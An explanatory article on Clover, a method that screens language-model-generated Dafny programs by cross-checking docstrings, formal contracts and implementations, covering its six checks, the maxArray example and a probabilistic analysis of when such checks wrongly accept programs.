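# Cross-checking docstrings, formal contracts and code for mutual consistency

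## What do a docstring, a contract and an implementation each say, and what does a verifier leave unchecked?

Cross-checking is a way of screening computer programs, especially those written by language models. Each program comes with an English description of what it should do and a formal statement of its behaviour in a notation that a computer can analyse. Automatic checks compare the three, and the system accepts the program only if every comparison succeeds. The best-known design of this kind is *Clover*, which Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023) built at Stanford University and VMware Research for the programming language Dafny.

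Cross-checking addresses a difficulty in formal verification, an older technique in which a computer proves mathematically that a program meets a specification. Sun and colleagues divide verification into three jobs: translating the program into mathematics, writing a formal specification of what it should do, and proving that the program meets the specification. Software already does the first job and much of the third, but the second has traditionally required a human expert, which limits how much generated code can be verified. A language model can draft the specification too, but then the code is verified against a draft that nobody has read, and cross-checking is meant to scrutinize that draft.

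### One small method

The Dafny language comes with a verifier, a program that tries to prove that code meets its formal specification on every permitted input. When Leino presented the language in *Dafny*, most full proofs of correctness were still done with pen and paper or with a proof assistant that a person guides step by step, but automatic tools were beginning to take over that work.

The maxArray method below is adapted from one of the textbook examples that Sun and colleagues use, with added comments and small changes to the docstring and loop. It finds the largest element of an array, a numbered row of values, here integers.

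```
// Finds the maximum of the numbers in a and gives it back as m.
method maxArray(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  // precondition
  requires a.Length >= 1
  // postconditions
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < a.Length ==> a[j] <= m
  ensures exists j :: 0 <= j < a.Length && a[j] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    // loop invariants
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> a[j] <= m
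    invariant exists j :: 0 <= j < i && a[j] == m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The opening comment is the docstring, which describes in ordinary language what the function should do. It is for human readers, and Dafny ignores it.

The lines that begin with `requires` and `ensures` form the contract. A precondition, written after `requires`, must hold before the method runs, and the caller is responsible for meeting it. Here, the array must have at least one element. A postcondition, written after `ensures`, is what the method guarantees when it finishes. The first postcondition here is that no element of the array is larger than m, and the second is that at least one element equals m. Both are needed, because a method that returned the largest element plus one would meet the first, and a method that always returned `a[0]` would meet the second even when a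 later element was larger.

The implementation, the code that runs, is between the braces. It takes the first element as a provisional maximum, then goes through the array and replaces that maximum whenever it finds a larger element. The `invariant` lines have no effect when the program runs. They state facts that hold on every iteration of the loop, and the verifier needs them for its proof. Sun and colleagues still count them as part of the code, because they make no sense apart from the loop, and use "annotations", their word for the contract, only for preconditions and postconditions.

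The docstring, contract and implementation overlap but carry different information. The docstring doesn't mention the empty array, so the reader has to work out that it has no maximum, whereas the contract excludes it explicitly. Only the implementation specifies the steps of the search. A program that scanned the array from right to left would also satisfy the contract.

### How the proof works

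Herbert, Leino and Quaresma's *Using Dafny, an Automatic Program Verifier* describes how Dafny proves that a program meets its contract. Dafny first translates both into Boogie, an intermediate language designed for verification. The translation ensures that if the Boogie version is correct, the Dafny program is too. The Boogie tool then generates logical formulas, called verification conditions, and passes them to Z3, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. An SMT solver looks for values that make a formula true, using built-in rules for integers, arrays and similar objects. To prove a verification condition, Z3 looks for values that would make it false. If it can establish that there are none, the condition holds for all values.

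The Dafny documentation lists what these conditions cover. Every precondition must hold at each call to the method, and every postcondition must hold just before the method returns. Each array access must fall inside the array, and each division must be legitimate. Each loop invariant must hold before the loop starts and at the end of every pass.

The invariants matter because an array can have any length, so the verifier cannot simply follow the loop to its end. It argues by induction instead. In maxArray the invariants hold at the start, when i is 1 and m is `a[0]`, the only element examined so far. Then comes the step from one pass to the next. For the second invariant, with n for the length of the array and m' for the value of m after the pass, the formula amounts to this:

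```
given   1 <= i < n
        a[j] <= m    for every j from 0 to i-1
        m' = the larger of m and a[i]
prove   a[j] <= m'   for every j from 0 to i
```

Any numbers that satisfy the first three lines also satisfy the last, so the invariant still holds after the pass. When the loop stops, i is no longer less than n, and the first invariant keeps it from exceeding n, so i equals n. Replacing i with n in the other two invariants gives the two postconditions. The verifier also has to show that the loop stops. The distance n − i shrinks by one on every pass and cannot fall below zero, and Dafny usually finds such a measure automatically.

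A finished proof establishes that, for every array of one or more integers, maxArray terminates, never reads outside the array and returns a value that meets both postconditions. *VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests can reveal bugs on particular inputs but cannot prove that there are none.

A failed proof tells us less than a successful one, because the code may break its contract or the solver may be unable to do the mathematics. Herbert and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with a method that returns false only if it receives three positive integers for which a³ + b³ = c³. Fermat's last theorem implies that no such integers exist, so the method always returns true, as its postcondition requires. Dafny nevertheless reports that the postcondition might not hold.

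In their other main example, a method swaps the contents of two memory cells by adding and subtracting, with no temporary variable. Dafny verifies this technique for two ordinary variables but rejects it when the method reaches the cells by reference. The rejection is correct, because if a caller passes the same cell twice, the arithmetic leaves a zero in it. Herbert and colleagues list several repairs. The programmer can add a precondition that the two cells differ, rewrite the postcondition to allow the zero, or change the code so that it works for any pair. Dafny will verify each repair, but the right one depends on what the programmer wanted the method to do, which can't be determined from the verifier's input.

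### A correct proof of the wrong thing

Suppose someone asks in English for a program that sorts a list. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) considers a contract for this task that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A real sorting program meets this contract, but so does a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list, because an empty list has no two elements out of order. A verifier will prove either program correct with respect to the contract. The contract is missing a second postcondition, that the output contain the same items as the input, and the verifier cannot detect the omission because it does not read the English request.

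The official Dafny tutorial says that Dafny proves the code matches the annotations, assuming the annotations are correct. The programmer therefore has to write contracts without bugs instead of code without bugs. The tutorial says this is often easier, because contracts tend to be shorter and more direct than code. That seems fair for maxArray, although even there the contract takes two postconditions, and it would be easy to forget the second.

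Amster and colleagues assembled 182 such cases from 62 textbook programs in the Clover benchmark. In each, someone had altered the docstring, the contract, or both the contract and the code, so that the contract no longer matched the docstring. All 182 still verify in Dafny. Because the design required every example to pass the verifier, this result doesn't indicate how often contracts are wrong in practice, but it does show that a verifier alone does not protect against this kind of defect.

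Barry Boehm distinguished verification from validation in a 1984 article. Lecture slides from UC Irvine summarize his definition of verification as the question "Am I building the product right?" and his definition of validation as "Am I building the right product?" The empty-list program passes verification but fails validation.

Boehm's longer definition of validation is about compliance with the software's requirements, while the National Academies define validation as showing that a system meets its operational goals. A docstring is a written requirement, and written requirements can be wrong or incomplete. Comparing a contract with its docstring is therefore only partial validation, because it doesn't check whether the docstring itself is correct and complete.

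### Three pairs

Three artifacts make three pairs, which Sun and colleagues arrange as a triangle:

```
                    docstring
                   /         \
      ordinary    /           \    ordinary
      language   /             \   language
                /               \
         contract --------------- implementation
                      proof
```

A prover can settle only the bottom edge. Contract and implementation are both formal texts with an exact meaning, so a verifier can check for all inputs whether the code meets the contract. The proof runs in one direction only. It shows that the code does everything the contract requires, but the contract may require very little, as the empty list example shows. Clover therefore tests each edge in both directions, and the verifier performs only one of these six checks.

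The two upper edges both connect to the docstring, which is written in English. English has no agreed translation into logic, so there is no formula to give a solver. If "maximum" were changed to "minimum" in the docstring of maxArray, Dafny would still prove the method correct. Detecting the change requires understanding the sentence, and an automatic system uses a language model for that. The model may read two texts and judge whether they agree, or it may translate one artifact into the form of another so that a more exact tool can compare the results. Either way, the verdict depends on the model's interpretation of the English, which has not been proved correct.

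The system as a whole can therefore err in two ways. A false acceptance is an incorrect set of artifacts that passes every check, and a false rejection is a correct set that fails at least one. Sun and colleagues call these false positives and false negatives. The Fermat method would be a false rejection, as would a correct program that a judge turned down over a harmless difference in wording. False acceptances are more serious because they put a faulty program into use with a machine-checked proof attached, whereas after a false rejection a model can try again or a person can take a look. But neither rate means much without the other, since a system that rejected everything would have no false acceptances.

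### Agreement with one another, agreement with the user

Sun and colleagues describe their approach as trading a hard check, correctness, for an easier one, consistency. This is sensible if mistakes usually make the artifacts inconsistent. A model that misinterprets a request when writing the code may well interpret it correctly when writing the contract, and the two will then conflict.

The docstring, contract and code can also be jointly mistaken, meaning that they agree with one another but not with what the user wanted. Suppose a weather station records the number 9999 whenever its sensor fails, and a user wants the highest temperature of the day. A language model that hasn't been given this convention generates maxArray. Its docstring describes the result as the maximum value in the array, the contract defines that value correctly and the code finds it. Each pair is consistent, but on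 any day with a sensor failure the user gets 9999.

A false acceptance can thus arise in two ways. Sometimes the artifacts disagree and a check fails to detect it, which a better model or a stricter comparison could fix. In the weather station's case the artifacts agree, so no improvement in the comparisons would help. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the checks cannot detect an error if all three artifacts miss the same edge case. They did not encounter this in their experiments and expect it to be rare, because language models learn from a great deal of human writing and so tend to reflect human expectations. That is plausible for finding a maximum or sorting a list, where everyone wants the same result, but less obviously so for a program that depends on one user's private convention.

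Sun and colleagues hope to check code at scale this way, since a human expert cannot read all the code a language model produces. How far automatic checks can replace that expert depends on which wrong programs pass them, and on how much of a passing program's docstring, contract and code a person can safely leave unread.

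## How does the Clover check work, step by step?

Clover has a generation phase, which produces a docstring, a contract and an implementation, and a verification phase, which decides whether to accept them. Sun and colleagues put few restrictions on generation. A model may write code for an existing contract, a contract for old code, or both from a description. The verification phase works the same way in each case.

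What a pass shows still depends on who wrote the docstring. In the first version of their paper, Sun and colleagues allowed one model to write all three artifacts at once, while the published version assumes that a precise description already exists. If the user wrote that description, a program that agrees with it does something a person asked for, but if the model wrote it, agreement shows only that the model's three outputs are consistent with each other.

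The Clover hypothesis is that if a set of artifacts passes every check, the code meets its contract, the contract captures everything the code does, and both match the docstring. Dafny proves the first of these properties. The evidence for the other two comes mostly from reconstruction tests, in which a language model regenerates one artifact from another and the system compares the result with the original. If a contract contains as much information as the code, a competent programmer should be able to write equivalent code from the contract alone.

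Five of the six checks are reconstruction tests. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, did all the regenerating in the main experiments. Sun and colleagues illustrate the procedure with their own version of maxArray, which differs from the one above only in small details.

### Contract and implementation

Clover uses Dafny, not a language model, to check that the code meets its contract. Dafny attempts the proof described in the previous section, and Clover rejects the program if the attempt fails. maxArray passes this check.

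As the empty-list example showed, this proof cannot expose a weak contract. Clover therefore also tests whether the contract contains enough information to rebuild the code. The model receives the method's signature, which is the line that gives its name, inputs and outputs, together with the contract and a placeholder for the body:

```
method foo(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  // the precondition and postconditions of maxArray stand here
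{
  // placeholder: the model writes the body
}
```

The name maxArray has become `foo`, so that the model cannot guess the task from it. The prompt contains no worked examples. It tells the model to replace the placeholder with code that Dafny can verify, without helper functions and without touching the signature or the contract. GPT-4 succeeded on its first try. In outline, and without any loop invariants, its code does this:

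```
set m to a[0]
for each i from 0 up to a.Length - 1
    if a[i] is larger than m, set m to a[i]
```

This loop starts at 0 instead of 1, so it compares the first element with itself, which does no harm.

The model gets up to three tries. If its code does not compile, it receives the error messages and tries again. The first version that compiles goes on to the comparison. Sun and colleagues describe these messages inconsistently. Their algorithm and main description mention only the compiler, but a later passage implies that the model also receives the verifier's messages. Compiler messages mostly help the model fix its syntax, whereas verifier messages would also push it towards code that meets the contract. In the algorithm as printed, code that compiles but violates the contract can still reach the comparison.

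To compare the two implementations, Clover runs both on five inputs and checks that the outputs agree. For maxArray the inputs are these:

```
[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]    [-1, -2, -3, -4, -5]    [0, 0, 0]    [5, 10]    [99]
```

In all five tests, the largest element is at the beginning or the end. A method that returned the larger of the first and last elements would pass them all, although it would return 4 for `[3, 9, 4]`. Suppose this faulty method were the original, and its contract required only that m be an element of the array, which the method satisfies. If a model then wrote a correct search for the maximum from the docstring, its code would produce the same five outputs, and the comparison would not reveal the fault. Clover would have to catch it elsewhere, most likely when it compares contracts.

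Sun and colleagues concede that the test is imprecise but consider it sufficient for programs of textbook difficulty. They treat the comparison method as replaceable and mention two stronger ones. Concolic testing combines ordinary runs with a solver that searches for inputs that reach other branches, and a formal equivalence proof would cover all inputs. The benchmark supplies the five test inputs, so anyone who applies Clover to new code needs another source of inputs.

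### Docstring and contract

In the docstring-to-contract check, the model receives the docstring and the signature and writes the preconditions and postconditions. In the input that Sun and colleagues print for this check, the method is still called maxArray, but the docstring already contains the information in that name.

The prompt includes an instruction to write the weakest preconditions and the strongest postconditions, meaning that the contract should exclude as few inputs as possible and specify the result as fully as possible. Without this instruction the comparison would make little sense, because many contracts of intermediate strength are true of maxArray and a model could reasonably produce any of them. The prompt also contains other rules, such as not defining new functions and not assuming that an array has any elements.

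Clover attaches the new contract to an empty method body and compiles it, again with up to three tries and the compiler's error messages as feedback. GPT-4 needed the help. It was used to older versions of Dafny, and on its first try it almost always left out the `reads` clause that declares which array the code may read. For maxArray, however, its first try was correct. Condition by condition, the new contract compares with the original as follows, where k stands for a position in the array:

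```
                         original                 regenerated
array is not empty       a.Length >= 1            a.Length > 0
no element exceeds m     m >= a[k] for every k    a[k] <= m for every k
m occurs in the array    m == a[k] for some k     a[k] == m for some k
```

The two contracts have the same meaning but different wording, so a comparison of the texts would fail. Clover instead has Dafny prove that they are logically equivalent. A script prepares a template that turns each set of preconditions or postconditions into a predicate, a named condition that is either true or false. The template then states two lemmas, which are statements for Dafny to prove. For maxArray they amount to this, with `<==>` for "if and only if":

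```
pre_eq     for every array a:
               a.Length >= 1  <==>  a.Length > 0

post_eq    for every array a that meets both preconditions, and every integer m:
               m meets the original postconditions  <==>  m meets the regenerated ones
```

The first lemma states that the two contracts allow the same inputs, and the second states that they accept the same results. The template leaves the proof of each lemma empty, so Dafny has to find it automatically, which it does for maxArray.

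Both directions of the "if and only if" matter. Suppose the original contract lacked its requirement that m occur in the array. Every result that satisfied the regenerated contract would still satisfy the original, so a one-way comparison could succeed. The two-way lemma would fail because only the weakened original allows cases such as the array `[3]` with m equal to 4.

The method is sound, meaning that if Dafny proves the lemmas, the contracts really are equivalent. But Dafny sometimes fails to prove lemmas that are true. Sun and colleagues give the example of only_once, a method that reports whether a value called `key` occurs exactly once in an array. The two postconditions amount to this, with b for the method's answer:

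```
original       b  <==>  the count of key in multiset(a[..]) is 1

regenerated    b  <==>  a[i] == key for some position i, and
                        whenever a[i] == key, a[j] != key for every later j
```

The original contract turns the array into a multiset, which records how often each value occurs, and checks that the count for `key` is 1. The regenerated contract instead checks that `key` occurs at some position and that no occurrence is followed by another. The two are equivalent, but proving this requires connecting a count to statements about positions, which Dafny does not do without help. Clover rejected only_once at this check even when the model had ten attempts. A regenerated contract that also used a multiset would probably have passed, so the verdict on a correct program can depend on how the model writes the contract.

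*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) reports the same limitation with a related kind of proof. The tool has Dafny prove that a contract allows only one output for each input. Of 3,910 verified methods, 72 had contracts that met this condition, but Dafny could not prove it unaided. The attempts failed after a median of 3.7 seconds, which suggests that more time would not have helped. The proofs needed additional steps, with a median length of 32 lines. Clover's template has room for such steps, but its procedure does not supply them.

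The model translates the contract back into a docstring that should capture every detail, without seeing the original docstring. It does this three times in one session. It gets no compiler feedback because docstrings aren't compiled.

For maxArray, GPT-4 wrote, "This method returns the maximum value, m, in the integer array a". It then restated the two postconditions in words, that m is at least as large as every element and that m is in the array. The original docstring is a short phrase about finding the maximal element, which implies both postconditions.

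GPT-4 also judges whether two docstrings match. In a separate call, with no record of having written either one, it answers yes or no to whether they describe exactly the same functional behaviour, ignoring differences in how the method works internally. All three generated docstrings can be compared this way, and one yes is enough to pass. In the checks that produce code or contracts, the extra tries are instead used to repair errors, and only one version is compared.

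The prompt instructs the judge, GPT-4, to make sure that all details are the same, but Sun and colleagues found that it applied a looser standard. It detected contradictions but often missed information that appeared in only one of the two docstrings. It would probably reject "minimum" in place of "maximum", but it might accept a docstring that described m only as a value no smaller than any element. Weak contracts tend to produce this kind of omission when a model translates them faithfully into English. Amster and colleagues, whose later tool claimcheck focuses on this comparison, name Clover's version as its closest predecessor.

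Dafny's proof can reject equivalent contracts, whereas the five-input test and the judge are more likely to accept artifacts that differ. Of the four checks that involve the docstring, only the docstring-to-contract check ends in an exact comparison, so it is the most likely to expose a small discrepancy between the docstring and the contract.

### Docstring and implementation

Writing code from a docstring is the most familiar task for a language model. The model receives the docstring and the signature and writes an implementation without a contract. It has up to three tries, and the comparison uses the same five inputs as before.

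In this check the feedback comes only from the compiler. Sun and colleagues wanted the regenerated code to depend on the docstring alone, and a message from the Dafny verifier, such as a warning that a postcondition might not hold, could reveal something about the contract. They don't print the code that GPT-4 wrote for maxArray at this step, but they report a pass with a single attempt.

In the other direction, the model receives the implementation and writes a docstring for it. Clover removes the contract but puts the preconditions back into the body as `assert` statements, which state that a condition holds at that point in the program. For example, the body of maxArray begins by reading `a[0]`, which does not exist if the array is empty. Without the assertion, the model could not tell whether the author had excluded empty arrays or forgotten them. Clover prompts the model to treat the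 assertions as preconditions and to leave out implementation details. As with the back-translation of the contract, the model writes three docstrings, and the check passes if the judge answers yes for at least one. maxArray passes this check too.

The loop invariants stay in the code that the model reads. Sun and colleagues count them as code because Clover has to be able to separate the contract from the code and regenerate the code from it. In maxArray, the invariants mention i, a counter that exists only inside the method body. If they were part of the contract, they would show that the original code has a loop with a counter running up to the length of the array, which would make regenerating the code a much easier test. Preconditions and postconditions mention only the method's inputs and outputs, and Sun and colleagues argue that they contain everything needed to reconstruct the code.

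This division has a drawback in the check from code to docstring. In maxArray, the second and third invariants become the two postconditions once i reaches the length of the array. A model that describes this code can therefore work from the invariants instead of the instructions that run, in which case its docstring partly describes the contract. The risk is limited as long as Dafny has proved that the invariants hold. But an invariant may be weaker than what the loop does, and a model that relied on it could describe the code less precisely than it would from the instructions.

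### The whole procedure

With d for the docstring, a for the contract and c for the implementation, the verification phase comes down to this:

```
code meets contract       Dafny proves that c meets a
contract to code          write c' from a            c' and c agree on five inputs
docstring to contract     write a' from d            Dafny proves a' <==> a
contract to docstring     write d1, d2, d3 from a    judge matches at least one with d
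docstring to code         write c' from d            c' and c agree on five inputs
code to docstring         write d1, d2, d3 from c    judge matches at least one with d

Writing c' or a':  up to 3 tries, stopping at the first version that compiles
Each check:        up to k attempts, of which one must succeed
Accept (d, a, c) only if all six checks succeed
```

The number k is separate from the three tries. A try is one call to the model within an attempt, and an attempt is a complete run of a check, including the comparison. For the six checks, numbered by e, and the attempts, numbered by r, the rule is:

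```
accept   <==>   for every e from 1 to 6
                there is an r from 1 to k
                such that attempt r at check e succeeds
```

The checks need not succeed in the same round. A program can pass the contract-to-code check on its second attempt and the docstring-to-contract check on its ninth.

Repetition helps because a language model's output varies between runs. If GPT-4 writes invalid Dafny three times in a row, the attempt fails even if the program being checked is correct. Sun and colleagues found that Clover accepted 45 of 60 correct programs with k = 1 and 52 with k = 10. Repeating the proof that the code meets its contract adds little, since Dafny receives the same input each time.

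Extra attempts help incorrect programs too. With k = 10, the model can write thirty docstrings for a single check, and the program passes that check if the judge accepts any of them. Because the judge is lenient, the two checks that end in a docstring become much easier to pass. Whether a larger k is safe overall therefore depends on the remaining checks, mainly docstring to contract. There, a wrong contract fails the equivalence proof unless, in one of its ten attempts, the model misreads the docstring in exactly the way that matches the faulty contract. Sun and colleagues offer a probability model of when this is unlikely.

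### What Clover requires of a program

Clover assumes that the docstring, the contract and the code each determine a single output for every permitted input, because it compares the outputs of the original and regenerated code. For example, a method might return the position of a largest element, with no rule for ties. On the array `[0, 0, 0]`, the original might return the first position and the regenerated code the last. Both would be correct, but Clover would reject the program because the outputs differ. Tasks with several acceptable answers are therefore out of scope unless the description says which answer to choose.

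Silva and colleagues state this condition precisely for contracts: for every input that meets the precondition, exactly one output must satisfy the postconditions. The maxArray contract meets this condition. If m₁ and m₂ both satisfy the contract for the same array, then m₁ ≤ m₂, because m₁ is an element of the array and m₂ is at least as large as every element. By the same argument, m₂ ≤ m₁, so they are equal.

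Their tool checks for uniqueness directly. It writes a small method that calls the original twice with equal inputs, and Dafny must prove that the two results are equal. When Dafny verifies a call, it uses only the called method's contract, not its body, so the proof succeeds only if the contract allows just one result for each input. Clover has no such proof. It relies on people to select suitable programs and on the contract-to-code check to detect contracts that are too weak.

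Each program must also consist of a single method without helper functions, because Sun and colleagues wanted to begin with the simplest case. Amster and colleagues, who reused the benchmark, confirm that none of its programs declares a helper function, predicate or data type. Sun and colleagues also tried Clover on MBPP-DFY-50, a set of 50 small programs that other researchers had translated by hand from Python into Dafny. They had to exclude 17 of the 50, 15 because they needed auxiliary functions or predicates and two because their docstrings were too vague to determine a unique output. They also rewrote one of the remaining programs to remove a helper method that swapped two elements. The share of programs out of scope is probably higher in ordinary software, where most methods call others.

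The procedure can be used with languages other than Dafny. Sun and colleagues also tried it with Verus, a verifier for part of Rust, after adding a few examples of Verus syntax to the prompts. The model must be able to write the language being checked, and the open model CodeLlama-34b could not write Dafny well enough. The checks cover only what a program computes. A contract can require that an array end up sorted, but it cannot easily prescribe a sorting algorithm, and Clover does not check how fast the code runs.

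The last condition is that function names must not reveal the task. Sun and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 sometimes wrote correct code from an incomplete docstring or contract, and that a descriptive signature alone could reveal the task. This undermines a reconstruction test, because a model that infers the author's intent will fill the gap that the test should expose. They replaced the names with generic ones such as `foo`, which removes the most obvious clue but not all of them. If a function takes an array and returns a number m, with a postcondition that m is at least as large as every element, a model may well infer that it should find the maximum, even if the contract never requires m to be in the array.

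## When does regenerating one artifact from another reveal a disagreement?

The docstring-to-contract check compares the original contract with one that a language model wrote from the docstring. If they differ, the original may be wrong, or the model may have misread the docstring. If they agree, both may be right, or the model may have made the same mistake as the contract's author. In an appendix to the Clover paper, Sun and colleagues work out how a language model must behave for the result to be informative.

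### A model of one check

The analysis covers a single test, in which the language model generates output from an artifact x and the system compares that output with an artifact y. In the docstring-to-contract check, x is the docstring and y is the original contract.

Sun and colleagues compare artifacts only by meaning, so they sort each kind into equivalence classes whose members all mean the same thing. Two contracts belong to the same class if they are logically equivalent, two implementations if they give the same output for every input, and two docstrings if a human expert would take them to mean the same thing.

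They also assume that each pair is either consistent or not, and call the set of consistent pairs G. The test is meant to approximate G, which must meet two conditions. Replacing an artifact with an equivalent one never changes whether a pair is in G, and each artifact is consistent with at most one equivalence class of artifacts of the other kind. All contracts consistent with a given docstring are therefore equivalent.

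The language model is represented as a "transfer model" M, where M(x, y') is the probability that it generates y' given x. Adding these probabilities over a class of outputs with the same meaning gives the probability that the model's output has that meaning. Sun and colleagues assume that, for every x, one class has a higher total than any other; f(x) denotes that class here. The check samples one y' from the model and accepts if y' is in the same class as y.

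Suppose a model generates many contracts from the docstring of maxArray. Of these, 70% are equivalent to the correct contract, 20% omit the condition that m occur in the array, and the rest contain various other errors. Then f(x) is the class of correct contracts. A correct original contract passes 70% of the time, and one with the same omission passes 20% of the time.

### Alignment and concentration

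Two assumptions connect the model's behaviour with the truth. Alignment means that the model's most likely output is usually right. The probability that y belongs to f(x) is called c1 for consistent pairs and c0 for inconsistent ones, and c1 should be close to 1 and c0 close to 0. A pair contributes to c0 when the model systematically misreads x, so that it usually writes y even though y is wrong for x.

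Concentration describes how the probability spreads over the classes. If the pair is consistent and y belongs to f(x), then f(x) should have a total probability of at least l (Sun and colleagues give 30% as an example). If the pair is inconsistent and y is outside f(x), no class other than f(x) should have more than a negligible probability u. Each condition may fail for some pairs, but holds with probability at least p_c, which is close to 1.

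The model can therefore make many mistakes, as long as it rarely makes the same one twice. The maxArray example violates this condition because one particular error occurs 20% of the time.

The bound for a consistent pair is a product. With probability c1, y belongs to f(x). Given that, with probability at least p_c, the model's output lands in f(x) at least a share l of the time. An inconsistent pair falls under one of three cases:

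```
case                                      probability of case    chance of acceptance
y is in f(x)                              c0                     at most 1
y is outside f(x), concentration holds    (1 - c0) · p_c         at most u
y is outside f(x), concentration fails    (1 - c0) · (1 - p_c)   at most 1
```

Multiplying along each row and adding the rows gives the second line of the theorem:

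```
consistent pair      P(accept)  >=  l · p_c · c1
inconsistent pair    P(accept)  <=  c0 + (1 - c0) · p_c · u + (1 - c0) · (1 - p_c)
```

If concentration holds more often than p_c, both bounds remain valid.

### What repetition changes

Sun and colleagues do not estimate the five quantities separately, so the values here are only an illustration. Let c1 and p_c be 0.95, l be 0.3, c0 be 0.02 and u be 0.01. Then:

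```
consistent pair      at least  0.3 · 0.95 · 0.95        =  0.27
inconsistent pair    at most   0.020 + 0.009 + 0.049    =  0.08
```

More than half of the 0.08 comes from the last term, where concentration fails and the proof assumes acceptance, so the true rate is probably lower.

With k attempts, of which one must succeed, l becomes 1 − (1 − l)^k and u becomes 1 − (1 − u)^k if the attempts are independent draws:

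```
attempts    consistent pair,     inconsistent pair,
            accepted at least    accepted at most
    1             0.27                 0.08
    3             0.59                 0.10
   10             0.88                 0.16
  100             0.90                 0.66
```

Sun and colleagues point out that repetition can widen the gap between the two rates. With these values, the gap widens only up to ten attempts. By then the rate for consistent pairs has nearly reached its ceiling of p_c · c1, about 0.90, while each further attempt adds another chance that a rare error will match.

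Requiring the most common output to match, instead of any output, would avoid this growth. With enough samples, the most common class is f(x), so the system would accept a share c1 (here 0.95) of the consistent pairs and a share c0 (here 0.02) of the inconsistent ones. More sampling can't reduce the share of inconsistent pairs accepted below c0, because for those pairs the most common output is the mistake.

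Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, tried a rule of this kind on code. They sampled 50 programs per task from OpenAI's GPT-4o, grouped those with identical outputs on a set of generated inputs, and returned a program only if the largest group was large enough. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks, the rule returned wrong programs for four tasks, and in all four the model had misunderstood the description. When they added one clarifying sentence to each description, the model solved the tasks. Four tasks is a small sample, but the result matches what the c0 term predicts, since more precise wording fixed errors that 50 samples had not caught.

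*Skeleton Coding* (Golatkar, Achille et al., 2026) derives a similar floor on the false acceptance rate of a judge that compares code with an informal contract. The rate is ε = β + (1 − β)e, where β is the share of violations that the contract's wording allows and e is the rate at which the judge accepts the others. A better judge lowers e but cannot bring the rate below β, which only more precise wording can reduce.

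They also calculate the probability that an accepted component is correct. If a share α of the components is correct and the judge accepts all of those, this probability is α / (α + (1 − α)ε). Applied to the ten-attempt figures above, the same formula gives a probability of at least 0.85 that an accepted pair is consistent if half of all pairs are consistent, and at least 0.38 if only one pair in ten is.

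### Do wrong outputs scatter?

For u to be negligible, errors must be varied. Other work on generated code makes the same assumption, which *UCoder* (2025) states as "correctness is singular while incorrectness is diverse". Sun and colleagues themselves warn that u may not be negligible in practice, and several experiments have found errors that repeat.

Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, had two small open models each write six programs for every easy task in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. Among the tasks where at least three of a model's six programs were wrong, five or six programs shared one wrong behaviour 31% of the time for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. When a wrong behaviour is that common, f(x) is wrong. The harm then goes beyond u, because correct artifacts tend to fail the check and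 artifacts with the common mistake tend to pass.

A contest problem in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) shows how far this can go. GPT-4o solved it with a probability of only 0.07, while its most common wrong behaviour had a probability of 0.23. Imagine a docstring-to-code check with this model, ten independent attempts and a perfect comparison:

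```
popular wrong program    1 - 0.77^10  =  0.93
correct program          1 - 0.93^10  =  0.52
```

The check would favour the wrong program. This problem is much harder than Clover's textbook methods, and it falls outside Clover's scope because it has several valid answers. But any hard task could have both a low success rate and one common error.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, measured how often errors produce no disagreement. If a task has one correct behaviour and two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one of them is wrong. The probability that two sampled programs disagree is therefore at most twice the probability that one sampled program is wrong. But a low probability of disagreement does not imply a low probability of error, since a model may write the same wrong program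 every time.

They tested 16 models on HumanEval and on MBPP, a larger set of basic Python tasks, with ten programs per task. On about a third of the tasks where a model made errors, its programs showed no disagreement. This share was similar for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much smaller Ministral 8B, so the stronger model's errors were no easier to detect, though it made fewer of them. For GPT-4o on MBPP, going from 10 programs to 50 raised the detection rate from 72% to 81%. Agreement was still useful evidence of correctness, since the average error rate on MBPP was 30% overall but 19% on tasks without disagreement. Some of the errors in that 19% may come from vague descriptions or faulty reference solutions.

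The size of c0 also depends on who wrote y. Suppose the checking model itself wrote a contract for each of 100 docstrings. It misreads five of them, and for each of those it writes one particular wrong contract 60% of the time and other wrong contracts the rest of the time. For the other 95 it is right 90% of the time, and its errors are scattered. On average 14.5 contracts are then wrong, and three of those belong to f(x), so c0 is about 0.21, ten times the value in the worked example. Sun and colleagues expect natural mistakes to be easier to reject than their own test cases, which they designed to get past Dafny. That may be true of mistakes in general, but not of those the checking model itself tends to make.

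### More than one right answer

The theorem requires each artifact to be consistent with only one class of the other kind, so it does not cover contracts that deliberately allow several outputs. Clover also excludes such tasks. Dai and colleagues call these tasks inexact and distinguish them from ambiguous ones. "Return a positive element of the list" is inexact, and the user may well be happy with any positive element. "Find three distinct elements that sum to zero" is ambiguous because "distinct" could refer to positions or to values, and the wording is probably a mistake. They cite a finding that about 30% of programming-contest problems have no unique correct output. The share varies a good deal between collections, and Ravuri and Amarasinghe excluded only 7 of 219 LiveCodeBench tasks for this reason.

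The same condition is a problem for the contract-to-code check, which is meant to expose weak contracts. Sun and colleagues excluded cases that violate the theorem's assumptions when they estimated its acceptance rates from their experiments, so they give no rate at which this check accepts incorrect programs. A weak contract allows several different programs, and the theorem puts no useful limit on how often the model will generate the one the author intended.

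### Imperfect comparisons

The proof also assumes a perfect equivalence check. Sun and colleagues do this for simplicity, because a real check's errors depend on both the original artifacts and what the model writes. When Dafny fails to prove a true equivalence, as with only_once, Clover accepts fewer consistent pairs.

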